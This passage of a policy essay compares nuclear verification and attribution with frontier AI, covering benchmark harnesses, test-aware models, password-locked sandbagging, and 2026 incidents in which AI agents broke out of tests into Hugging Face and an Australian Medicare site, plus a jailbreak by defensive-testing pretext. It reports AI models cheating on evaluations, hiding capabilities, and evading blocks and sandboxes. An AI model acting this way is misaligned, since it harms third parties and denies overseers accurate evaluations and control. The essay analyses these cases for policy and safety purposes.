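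The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* explains that only radioactive material proves an explosion was nuclear. A careful tester can keep nearly all of that material underground, and by one estimate North Korea contained more than 99.9 per cent of it in 2009. A test also does not show outsiders how many bombs a country has or whether they fit on a missile.

### Bombs without an acknowledged test

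The first nuclear weapon used in war, the gun-type uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima, had a design that nobody had exploded before. The American test three weeks earlier, in July 1945, used the more complex plutonium design. The uranium bomb's designers had tested its parts and trusted the physics, and they had only enough uranium for one bomb.

South Africa chose the same simple design for its six bombs. It had dug test shafts in the Kalahari Desert, but it put off the test after a Soviet satellite spotted the site in 1977 and Moscow and Western governments applied pressure. It then kept its bombs secret. In a crisis, it planned to confirm their existence privately to the United States and, if no help came, to test one openly.

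Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, though outside experts usually estimate that it has about 90. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, gave photographs of its nuclear plant to a British newspaper. Even without a test, Israel's neighbours have good reason to believe the arsenal exists, because experts can estimate how much plutonium its reactor has made.

One possible test remains in dispute. On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to watch for nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash over the far southern ocean. A bomb exploding in the air produces this pattern because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. A panel appointed by the White House concluded that the flash was probably not nuclear, partly because the satellite's two light sensors disagreed and nobody had found fallout. Many intelligence officials and weapons scientists thought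 it was a bomb, most likely an Israeli one, though no government has admitted responsibility. Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued in 2018 that radioactive iodine in Australian sheep supported the view that it was a nuclear explosion.

Israel is the only one of today's nine nuclear-armed states that has never openly tested a nuclear weapon. The other eight each gave their rivals at least one piece of physical evidence that was very hard to fake.

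### One model, two scores

An AI model's test score depends heavily on how the tester runs the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Human players solved every game. Testing a model also requires a harness, the software that shows the model each game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember.

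On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize foundation published two sets of scores for the model on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best result as 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed, which also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

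| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra did far better on the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than on the Standard harness at full effort. The 99.9 per cent run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

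Many news outlets compared the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol had used a different harness, the Standard one. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, the new model scored 62.7 per cent, still a very large gain. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much Sol's results could change without new training.

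Both of Astra's scores are correct. The lower one is better for comparing companies, and the higher one is closer to what a customer with OpenAI's own tools could achieve. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. On the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96 per cent of levels. But ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

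Two seismologists who use different formulas can get different estimates of the same explosion. Tests of an AI model can also differ because the harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools, changes what the model can do. A foreign government could measure Astra's strength correctly on one harness, then find a few weeks later that someone had written a better one with which Astra could do more.

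### Where the measurements run out

METR's time horizons for software tasks become unreliable above 16 hours because METR has too few long tasks. It reported in January 2026 that only 31 of its 228 tasks take a human expert eight hours or more. A model with a true success rate of 50 per cent on such tasks could easily score anywhere between 32 and 68 per cent on 31 of them by chance.

METR's time-horizon estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a plausible range of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. If time horizons double every four months, the two ends of that range are nearly 11 months of progress apart, which is about as long as the lag Amodei attributes to Chinese developers.

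GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to place, because it often cheated. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated three time horizons:

| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It based its judgment that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly on benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and partly on the general trend. OpenAI also had to approve METR's published account. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but a foreign government might not believe this.

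An army would also want to know how often a system fails, and a 50 per cent success rate is far too low for most military work. Completing 300 varied tasks in a row would show only that a model's failure rate was probably below 1 per cent. METR (2026) says it cannot estimate time horizons at 99 per cent reliability without a much larger and better set of tasks.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if it detects signs that it is being tested, whereas a warhead explodes the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. The model might follow rules that it would otherwise break, or do worse than it could on a test of dangerous skills.

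*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model read 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and answered questions about where each record came from. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For each American company that keeps its weights private, the newest model scored highest.

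This measurement also depends on its set-up. Most models rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use than those written by other models, whatever the task. The mix of transcripts could therefore change which model ranked highest, and the researchers had to correct for this.

Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they raise the possibility unprompted or act on their conclusion. Other evidence suggests that models sometimes do raise it unprompted. As Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 20 to 80 per cent. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

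Even good results are therefore hard to interpret. OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond their authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time with its usual restrictions off, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The score alone does not show whether Astra had become much better behaved or better at spotting this kind of test.

A developer can also hide a capability on purpose. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* that developers can train a model to fail tests of dangerous knowledge unless the user enters a password. A state that had to submit its model to foreign testers could try the same method.

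### Systems that outsiders never see

The best published score may not belong to the best existing model. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, and warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. It tested the early Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 but did not add the result to its chart until May.

OpenAI's work in mathematics gave outsiders an unusual look at unreleased systems. In August, about a month before Astra launched, the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an internal version of Astra. In September it said that another internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts from that model, covering 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI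 Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and had not announced a release date.

A proof is good evidence because readers do not have to trust the company that produced it. Many of OpenAI's proofs are in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. But a correct proof does not show how the company obtained it. OpenAI said it got most results using a single procedure and about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro's computing power. It did not publish its prompts or the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat claims that one agent solved a problem from one prompt as unverified until others can use the model.

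OpenAI chose to reveal this model's work. A government laboratory, or a company that feared theft or regulation, could use its best system in secret. The Soviet Union tried to keep its 1949 nuclear test secret, but wind carried detectable fallout over the Pacific. A training run produces no fallout, and outsiders can't tell from its power use how well it went.

### Bluff and false alarm

Suppose a country announces that it has an AI system able to disable its rival's defences. Before the announcement, the rival put the chance of this at 10 per cent. If the country really had such a system, it would certainly make the claim. If it did not, it would bluff with probability *f*. The rival should now believe the claim with probability:

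0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × *f*)

| Chance of the same claim without the system | Belief after the claim |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 18% |

An announced nuclear test is strong evidence that a country has a bomb, because a country without one can hardly produce a large explosion and the right radioactive gases. A claim about a secret AI system is weaker evidence, so a country might fail to deter anyone even if its claim is true.

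A country's silence about whether it has AGI does little to reassure a rival. If a country with AGI would keep it secret 70 per cent of the time, and a country without it would almost never claim to have it, then silence lowers the rival's estimate of the chance that the country has AGI only from 10 to about 7 per cent. A nervous government could then read a new data centre or a burst of mathematical results as a sign of AGI.

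Nuclear tests showed which countries could build a bomb, but not how many missiles they had or what a country that had never tested was doing. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, when he had only a handful that could reach America. Many Americans believed him, and the United States built more missiles, until satellite photographs exposed the bluff. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because it thought Saddam Hussein was rebuilding a nuclear programme, but it found none. Saddam later told his American interrogators that he had been reluctant to look weak in front of Iran.

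A country with a strong AI system could give a more convincing private demonstration by letting its rival set the task. If the rival chose ten hard problems and received correct answers within an hour, it could rule out most kinds of fraud. This would work best for mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reveal little of military use. To prove that it could break into a rival's military network, a country would have to show the rival the flaws it hoped to exploit. Success would also establish only the minimum the country could do, because no demonstration can prove that it has nothing better in reserve.

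### Whether AI has had its Hiroshima

The *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval published in Russian argues that AI has not yet had a Hiroshima, an event that turns fear into political action. AI models escaped from tests in 2026 and alarmed Washington, but the essay describes these escapes as ambiguous, remote from most people's lives and not yet very damaging. It says they are unlikely to sustain the pressure needed for lasting oversight, and warns against waiting for something worse.

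The Navier–Stokes proof is intellectually the most impressive candidate. Mathematicians believe it is technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), but few people can follow its 166 pages, and human researchers were already close to an answer. Specialists have disputed how original such work is. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. A general also would not know what a proof about fluids implies for a war.

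The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, has more obvious military significance. OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the company's systems, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). The target was real, so the result can't be attributed to an artificial benchmark. But the agents were not carrying out a military order, and their success against one technology company does not show what a state could do to a well-defended power grid or command network.

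In 1945, American officials considered demonstrating the bomb to Japan on an uninhabited site before using it in an attack. A panel of four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Others feared the bomb might not go off. The bombing of Hiroshima removed the doubt about the weapon because the destruction was visible and Truman announced the cause within a day.

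The American response to the incidents of 2026 fits the essay's argument fairly well, since it has consisted mainly of a voluntary accord, new task forces and requests for information. But the essay's comparison overstates the effect of Hiroshima. The 1946 plan for international control failed, and both superpowers went on to build thousands of bombs. The first treaty to restrict nuclear tests came only in 1963, after fallout from an American test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and the Cuban crisis had brought the superpowers close to war. It banned tests in the air, under water and in space, and the signatories moved their tests underground.

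## Tracing an attack to its source

The threat of retaliation deters only attackers who expect to be identified. Truman announced that the United States had bombed Hiroshima, but a later attacker might prefer to stay anonymous. Cold War strategists could mostly assume that the victim would know who had attacked, since they expected bombs to arrive on missiles or aircraft. Attribution, which means establishing who is responsible for an attack, is harder if someone hides the bomb in a ship, and harder still for many kinds of harm that people could do with AI.

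### From the launch to a suspect

Infrared satellites can spot the hot exhaust of a long-range missile soon after launch and locate the launch point, and radars follow the warhead. The victim of a missile from a Siberian silo would therefore know who fired it before the warhead landed. A launch from the open ocean is harder to trace, because at least six countries have submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

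Early warning and a reliable counterstrike deter open attacks, according to the National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021). To deter a hidden attack, a country must also be able to identify the culprit in time, and potential attackers must know that it can. Nuclear forensics, the scientific study of nuclear material and debris, supplies part of the evidence.

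Los Alamos National Laboratory divides the investigation of a nuclear explosion into stages. Sensors record the explosion, and teams collect debris and gas. Chemists measure the isotopes in these samples, and weapon scientists use the results to reconstruct the device. Government agencies then combine the reconstruction with intelligence to judge who was responsible.

The isotopes contain clues to the material's history. Uranium-236 hardly exists in nature, so finding it suggests that the uranium has been through a reactor. The share of plutonium-240 indicates how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, because weapon makers take fuel out early to keep that share low. Americium-241 helps to date plutonium. It forms as plutonium-241 decays, with a half-life of 14.3 years, and chemists remove it when they purify the metal. The time since the last purification is therefore roughly:

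age in years = 14.3 × log₂(1 + americium-241 / plutonium-241)

If a sample contains half as many atoms of americium-241 as of plutonium-241, a plant last purified it about 8.4 years ago, so it cannot have come straight from one that closed 20 years ago. This calculation is easiest for material that police seize before it is used, because an explosion changes the mixture of isotopes and scatters the material through rubble.

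### Missing samples and impatient leaders

Investigators can match debris to a country only if they know what that country's material looks like. The National Academies considered a complete worldwide collection of samples impossible. They also considered it unnecessary, because scientists can partly predict a material's characteristics from how a plant makes it. They were more worried about information the American government already had but kept in separate classified databases. Officials repeatedly told their committee that "the walls would come down" in an emergency, but the committee thought it a mistake to rely on this without rehearsing it.

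Political leaders may also want an answer before the scientists have one. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Forensics* (2010) predicted enormous pressure to release partial results after an explosion in the United States. An early mistake could lead to retaliation against the wrong country, and the National Academies list preventing this among the purposes of forensics.

Even a perfect match identifies only where the material came from. A thief could have stolen it, or an official could have sold it without permission. For such reasons, *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) supported better forensics but judged the prospects for deterring anonymous attacks uncertain.

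### How often investigators find the culprit

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think this debate pays too much attention to isotopes. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), they ask whether a government could give a bomb to a terrorist group and stay anonymous. There are no cases of nuclear terrorism to study, so they used a decade of data on conventional terrorist attacks.

| Attacks | Share that investigators traced to a group |
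|---|---|
| All attacks | 40 to 45% |
| Attacks that killed 100 or more people | 73% |
| Attacks that killed 10 or more on the soil of the US or a major ally | 97% (36 of 37) |

The overall figure comes from Leah's generally favourable review of Lieber and Press's article (*Article Review 25*, 2013). Lieber and Press explain the pattern by arguing that governments search harder after worse attacks. According to their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, the evidence usually comes from phone intercepts, informants, routine police work and tips from allies. A nuclear attack would set off the largest such search in history.

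The next step is to identify the group's sponsor. A government would give a bomb only to a group it had trusted for years, and few groups have more than one or two sponsors. In 2013, Lieber and Press counted only one sponsor of terrorism, Pakistan, that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make a bomb. They concluded that giving a bomb to terrorists would be as suicidal as firing it directly.

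The list of suspects has grown since then. Iran enriched enough uranium for several bombs, and in 2017 the United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism. But two or three suspects are still few enough to investigate thoroughly.

The 97 per cent comes from only 37 cases, so the true rate could be as low as about 86 per cent. The rate may also be lower for attacks by a government's proxy, because many terrorist groups want credit for their attacks, whereas a government would choose a group that could keep quiet. The percentages also do not show how long an investigation takes. After a bomb destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie in December 1988, prosecutors took almost three years to charge two Libyan agents.

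Leah points out that the argument assumes a state supplied the material, rather than an individual like A. Q. Khan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) likewise warned against treating the wider danger as solved. These are good objections to complacency about theft, but weaker objections to the narrower claim that a government could not count on getting away with supplying the material.

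### Harm without a residue

A victim of AI-enabled harm may have thousands of suspects. Millions of people can use the same hosted model, and anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight one. AI agents often use the same public hacking tools as human attackers, so investigators can learn little from the tools about who sent the agents.

The output of a model has no equivalent of americium-241. A fraudulent email looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it, and so does a program that exploits a software flaw. Investigators may be unable to tell whether anyone used AI. Speed and volume can reveal an agent, since no small human team could take thousands of different actions in a weekend, but a patient attacker could slow its agents down.

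Attackers can also fake digital clues more easily than isotopes. In February 2018, a cyberattack disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The attackers had planted clues in the code that pointed to North Korean hackers. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

That case also shows that investigators can find out who carried out a cyberattack. They look at the computers an attacker rents, the attacker's habits and mistakes, and intelligence from inside foreign governments. AI doesn't eliminate any of these sources of evidence. Lieber and Press's findings suggest that investigators would try hardest after an attack that killed many people. Smaller attacks, which AI makes easier to carry out, would get less attention.

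To trace an AI attack, an investigator has to find out which model did the damage, who was operating it, and whether any human ordered the attack. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, because a criminal in one country may use a model from a second on rented computers in a third, and an operator may not intend what the model does. The answers differed across three recent cases.

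| Case | Model | Operator | Human order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Claude | A Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | Yes |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI |
| Australian Medicare, June 2026 | An internal OpenAI model | OpenAI | None to get round the blocks, according to OpenAI |

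### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, closed the attackers' accounts and warned the affected organisations. On 13 November it published a report attributing the campaign, which it called GTG-1002, with high confidence to a group working for the Chinese state.

The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators had got round Claude's restrictions partly by telling it that it was doing defensive tests for a security company.

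Anthropic could trace the campaign because every instruction passed through its service. Its records showed which model was used and that people were directing it, but the records alone could not show who employed those people. Anthropic published too little technical evidence for outsiders to check its conclusion about China.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face began the investigation of the break-in to its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish. The company had logged more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions but did not know which model had taken them. It could have been a hosted model whose restrictions someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model without restrictions.

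Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models. The requests contained real attack commands, and the models' filters, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked them. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI to agents that were taking a test of hacking skills. On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, ten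 days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The match depended on records at both companies. OpenAI could have found the problem sooner from its own records, because in late May one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

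OpenAI could also investigate why the agents attacked. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes the agents' written reasoning, in which they discuss passing the test and sometimes note that Hugging Face is probably off limits. It concludes that they took dangerous actions "that no human directed". People had set up the test and reduced the models' restrictions, but nobody had told the agents to attack another company.

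Outsiders have only partly checked this. METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July.

### Medicare

The Australian government learned from OpenAI that one of the company's agents had broken into a Medicare statistics site. On 18 June 2026 the agent was researching public spending on medicines when it was repeatedly blocked on the site and got around the blocks. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said these included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

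OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, after the Hugging Face incident led it to review older tests. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the site. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message on the 11th. The agency told Australia's cyber authorities on the 15th and first asked OpenAI for details on the 22nd.

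OpenAI noticed nothing for about the first 58 of the 84 days before the email, and it spent the other 26 or so investigating. It later said that it had wanted to send a full account but should have shared its early findings sooner.

### Where the records are

In all three cases, the developer's records identified the model. A developer that hosts a model can record the instructions the model receives, which account sent them and when. These records have gaps, since customers can use false names or stolen accounts, but they give investigators somewhere to start.

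The developer has no such records when an attacker runs downloaded weights. If a criminal had attacked Hugging Face with a copy of GLM-5.2, the model's Chinese developer would have had no records to search. Hugging Face liked being able to analyse the attack without sending sensitive data to anyone else, and an attacker would value the same privacy. Investigators could still look for the computers that ran the model, especially if the attacker had rented them.

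A state that attacks with its own model also keeps the records, so the victim would have to rely on spies, traces in its own network, or the suspect's cooperation.

### Identifiers and reports

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI systems carry identifiers, somewhat like number plates. An agent could sign each request to a website with a secret key. The website would check the signature against a public register to find which company was responsible for the agent, then log the result. If OpenAI's agent had identified itself this way and somebody had been reading the logs, Services Australia could have contacted the company in June.

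An attacker would leave the identifier off. Websites could refuse agents without one, but an agent can pretend to be a person, and OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face with real users' credentials. Identifiers are therefore most useful for agents whose operators mean no harm, as in both OpenAI cases. Developers also need similar identifiers internally, because many of OpenAI's test runs shared one login for a software store, which makes it harder to tell which agent did what.

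Incident reporting would help victims who have not noticed an attack. OpenAI published its own reporting framework on 16 September, along with six reports. The reports did not include the Medicare case, although OpenAI had known about it for a month. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI puts incidents affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track" and aims to publish an initial notice of them as soon as possible.

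The law could set a deadline for reporting incidents. California already gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but its definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so the Medicare case might not qualify. A 15-day deadline starting when the developer discovered the incident in mid-August would have brought the news to Canberra only about 11 days earlier. Faster detection would have saved more time, but it requires developers to monitor their tests closely while they run.

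Reporting rules also depend on the honesty of the company that caused the harm, and no such rule would make a foreign military laboratory admit responsibility.

### Whom to punish

A threat of punishment deters a calculating attacker if:

(chance that the victim traces and punishes the attack) × (loss from punishment) > gain from attacking

In the earlier example of the stolen province, a 1 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation was enough to cancel a gain of 10. Governments usually answer cyberattacks with sanctions, criminal charges or cyberattacks of their own. If the attacker would lose only 20 from such a response, the chance of retaliation must exceed 50 per cent to deter the attack. Because the punishment is milder, deterring AI-enabled attacks may need better attribution than deterring nuclear ones. A harsher threat would be less believable, since few governments would bomb a country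 they were only 60 per cent sure was guilty.

The formula does not apply to an attack that nobody chose to make. OpenAI's agents did not weigh the risk of Australian retaliation against the value of the health statistics. But a penalty can still influence how carefully developers run tests. Suppose a test has a 2 per cent chance of causing a break-in, and spending $1 million on better isolation would cut this to 0.5 per cent. The isolation saves the developer money if the penalty for a break-in is above about $67 million. If investigators trace only half of such break-ins, the penalty has to be twice as high.

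If operators had to pay for harm whether or not they intended it, courts would not need to establish intent. Criminal law usually requires them to, and the Australian government sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching its own old records, but a company might not search if it expected very heavy penalties for what it found to ruin it. Lower penalties for prompt reports would reduce this problem.

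Intent matters much more if the operator is a foreign government. After Lieber and Press summarised their article in *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), a reader asked whether a state could give terrorists a bomb and then blame a rogue part of its own security forces. Press replied that no sane leader would risk his country in the hope that his enemies would believe this and show mercy.

Blaming a rogue AI would be a better excuse. AI agents did attack outsiders without orders in 2026, and a government would usually risk sanctions rather than destruction if the victim didn't believe it. The victim could ask to see the agents' instructions and reasoning, as OpenAI's outside reviewers did, and treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. But a government with secret military models would have good reason to refuse even if the attack had been an accident.

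## Likenesses that critics of the comparison understate

Most of the differences described so far come from the physics of the bomb or the nature of software. But some dangers of the nuclear age came from how governments, scientists and soldiers behaved around a powerful technology they did not fully understand. Those dangers could return with AI, even though it needs no uranium and spreads as files.

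### Racing a rival that has stopped

Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb believed they were racing Hitler. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, dates Germany's decision against a crash programme to June 1942. German officials expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, dates the major American commitment to September 1942, three months after Germany's decision. Over the next three years, the United States spent more than 100 times as much on the bomb as it had in the previous three.

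Ord finds almost no sign that the Allies spied on Germany's nuclear programme until late in the war, though they repeatedly sabotaged its supply of heavy water, which its reactor experiments needed. By the end of 1944 there was good evidence that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left Los Alamos, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

The essay lists several other races against rivals who were weaker than they seemed:

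| What a government feared | What its rival had | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, 1954–57 | About 30 of the main type in 1956 | The US built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers |
| Several hundred Soviet long-range missiles by 1961 (the "missile gap") | Four | The US rushed to build its own |
| A secret American germ-weapons programme, 1970s | Nothing, because Nixon had ended it in 1969 | The Soviet Union ran the largest such programme in history |

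The essay suggests that the scientists' fear of Germany may have brought the bomb forward by a decade. Its main example is the letter that Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939. But Katja Grace's study of Szilard, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises, found that the committee set up in response to the letter does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. Ord gives more credit to a British report of 1941. The head of the American committee kept it in his files, unseen by his scientists, until Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to ask why nobody had replied. The British had also started out of fear of a German bomb, so the essay is probably right that the fear mattered, but its estimate of a decade is a guess.

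Ord thinks racing was reasonable given what people knew. Germany had committed itself politically sooner than the United States, and it could afford a bomb programme, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the bomb. The mistake was to learn so little about the rival. Suppose a crash programme adds 30 units of danger, and failing to race a rival that is racing adds 100. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the rival is racing, the country should race, because racing adds 30 units and holding back adds an expected 40. If it could find out first, it would race only when the rival was racing, and the expected danger would fall to 12. The information would therefore prevent 18 units of expected danger, more than half of what the programme adds.

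Better information can also make a race worse. Ord points out that Germany would very likely have expanded its programme in 1942 if it had known about the American one.

### How Washington and Beijing see each other

China's AI developers really are competing with American ones, unlike the German bomb programme of 1943. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes Beijing's alarm when Anthropic released Mythos. Officials pushed Chinese companies to match it, and one of them, Z.AI, claimed in August to have done so. Its co-founder had told employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself.

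It is less clear whether the Chinese government is racing to AGI in the way Washington fears. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that American officials mistake a fiercely competitive commercial industry for a single state project. In its view, China cares less about having the best model than about low prices and wide use. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also says Chinese developers compete in other ways, partly because of the constraints on their industry.

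American companies have commercial reasons to prefer the more alarming account, which doesn't make their warnings false but is a reason to check them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Mark Zuckerberg warning senators in 2018 that restricting American innovation would let Chinese companies get ahead, just as Facebook faced new rules over a privacy scandal. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional panel that China was outspending the United States on AI three to one, while his company was winning Pentagon contracts.

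Beijing is also suspicious of American motives. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous and that the United States should keep its chip controls. According to Mint, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said two days later that American calls to slow AI down were "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War plan to hold back a rival. American officials who want a slowdown will have trouble convincing Beijing that they are sincere while they also try to preserve their country's lead.

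Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, recall that the Senate's Democratic leader said people were calling DeepSeek's January 2025 model release AI's "Sputnik moment". The parallel is better than he may have intended, because both were real achievements but poor evidence of a wider effort. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, did not show how many missiles Soviet factories were making, and DeepSeek's model was similarly poor evidence of a Chinese crash programme for AGI.

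Nuclear history supports spending heavily on intelligence gathering, and on talks with the rival, before starting a crash programme. The Soviet bomb of 1949 came sooner than American analysts expected, so the history gives no grounds for assuming that the rival has stopped.

### The cost of going first

Frontier models need a great deal of physical infrastructure, which critics overlook when they contrast huge nuclear plants with intangible software. Even as a share of the economy, the investment that four technology companies planned for 2026 exceeds the cost of the whole Manhattan Project, although some of that money goes abroad and much of it serves ordinary cloud customers. OpenAI's data-centre site in Abilene, Texas, has a planned capacity of about 1,200 megawatts, compared with about 240 megawatts for the largest Oak Ridge enrichment plant's own power station.

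Few players can afford to build either AGI or an atomic bomb. All five major powers that worked on a bomb during the Second World War had capable physicists, but only the United States, with British help, finished one. Scientific talent was a limit as well as money. Scientific work took just 8 per cent of the American project's budget, but Ord doubts that any country could have found many more first-rate scientists in time. Germany had driven many of its own abroad.

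The bomb was also a smaller advance in cost than in explosive power. Plutonium releases about three million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. But Ord notes that a Nagasaki-type bomb probably cost more than the TNT needed for an equal explosion, even excluding development costs. A technology can therefore advance suddenly by one measure and gradually by another, which weakens the contrast between an abrupt bomb and gradual AI.

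High costs make an agreement on frontier AI easier to negotiate, because only a few companies and governments have to take part. But costs can fall quickly after the first success. During the Second World War, the Americans gave up on using centrifuges to enrich uranium. Small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States later got them working with fairly minor design changes, and they proved far more efficient than the wartime methods. An agreement that depends on costs staying as high as they were for the first builder may therefore not last.

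Negotiators cannot rely on early cost forecasts. Britain's 1941 MAUD Report estimated that a uranium plant would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times that.

### Accidents that threaten the owner

On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One came down by parachute after going through most of its arming sequence. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. In 1983, again without any enemy action, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

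The bomb's designers also worried about an accident that could kill everyone. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. Further calculations convinced him and his colleagues that this was impossible. They were right, but wartime secrecy kept outsiders from checking their work.

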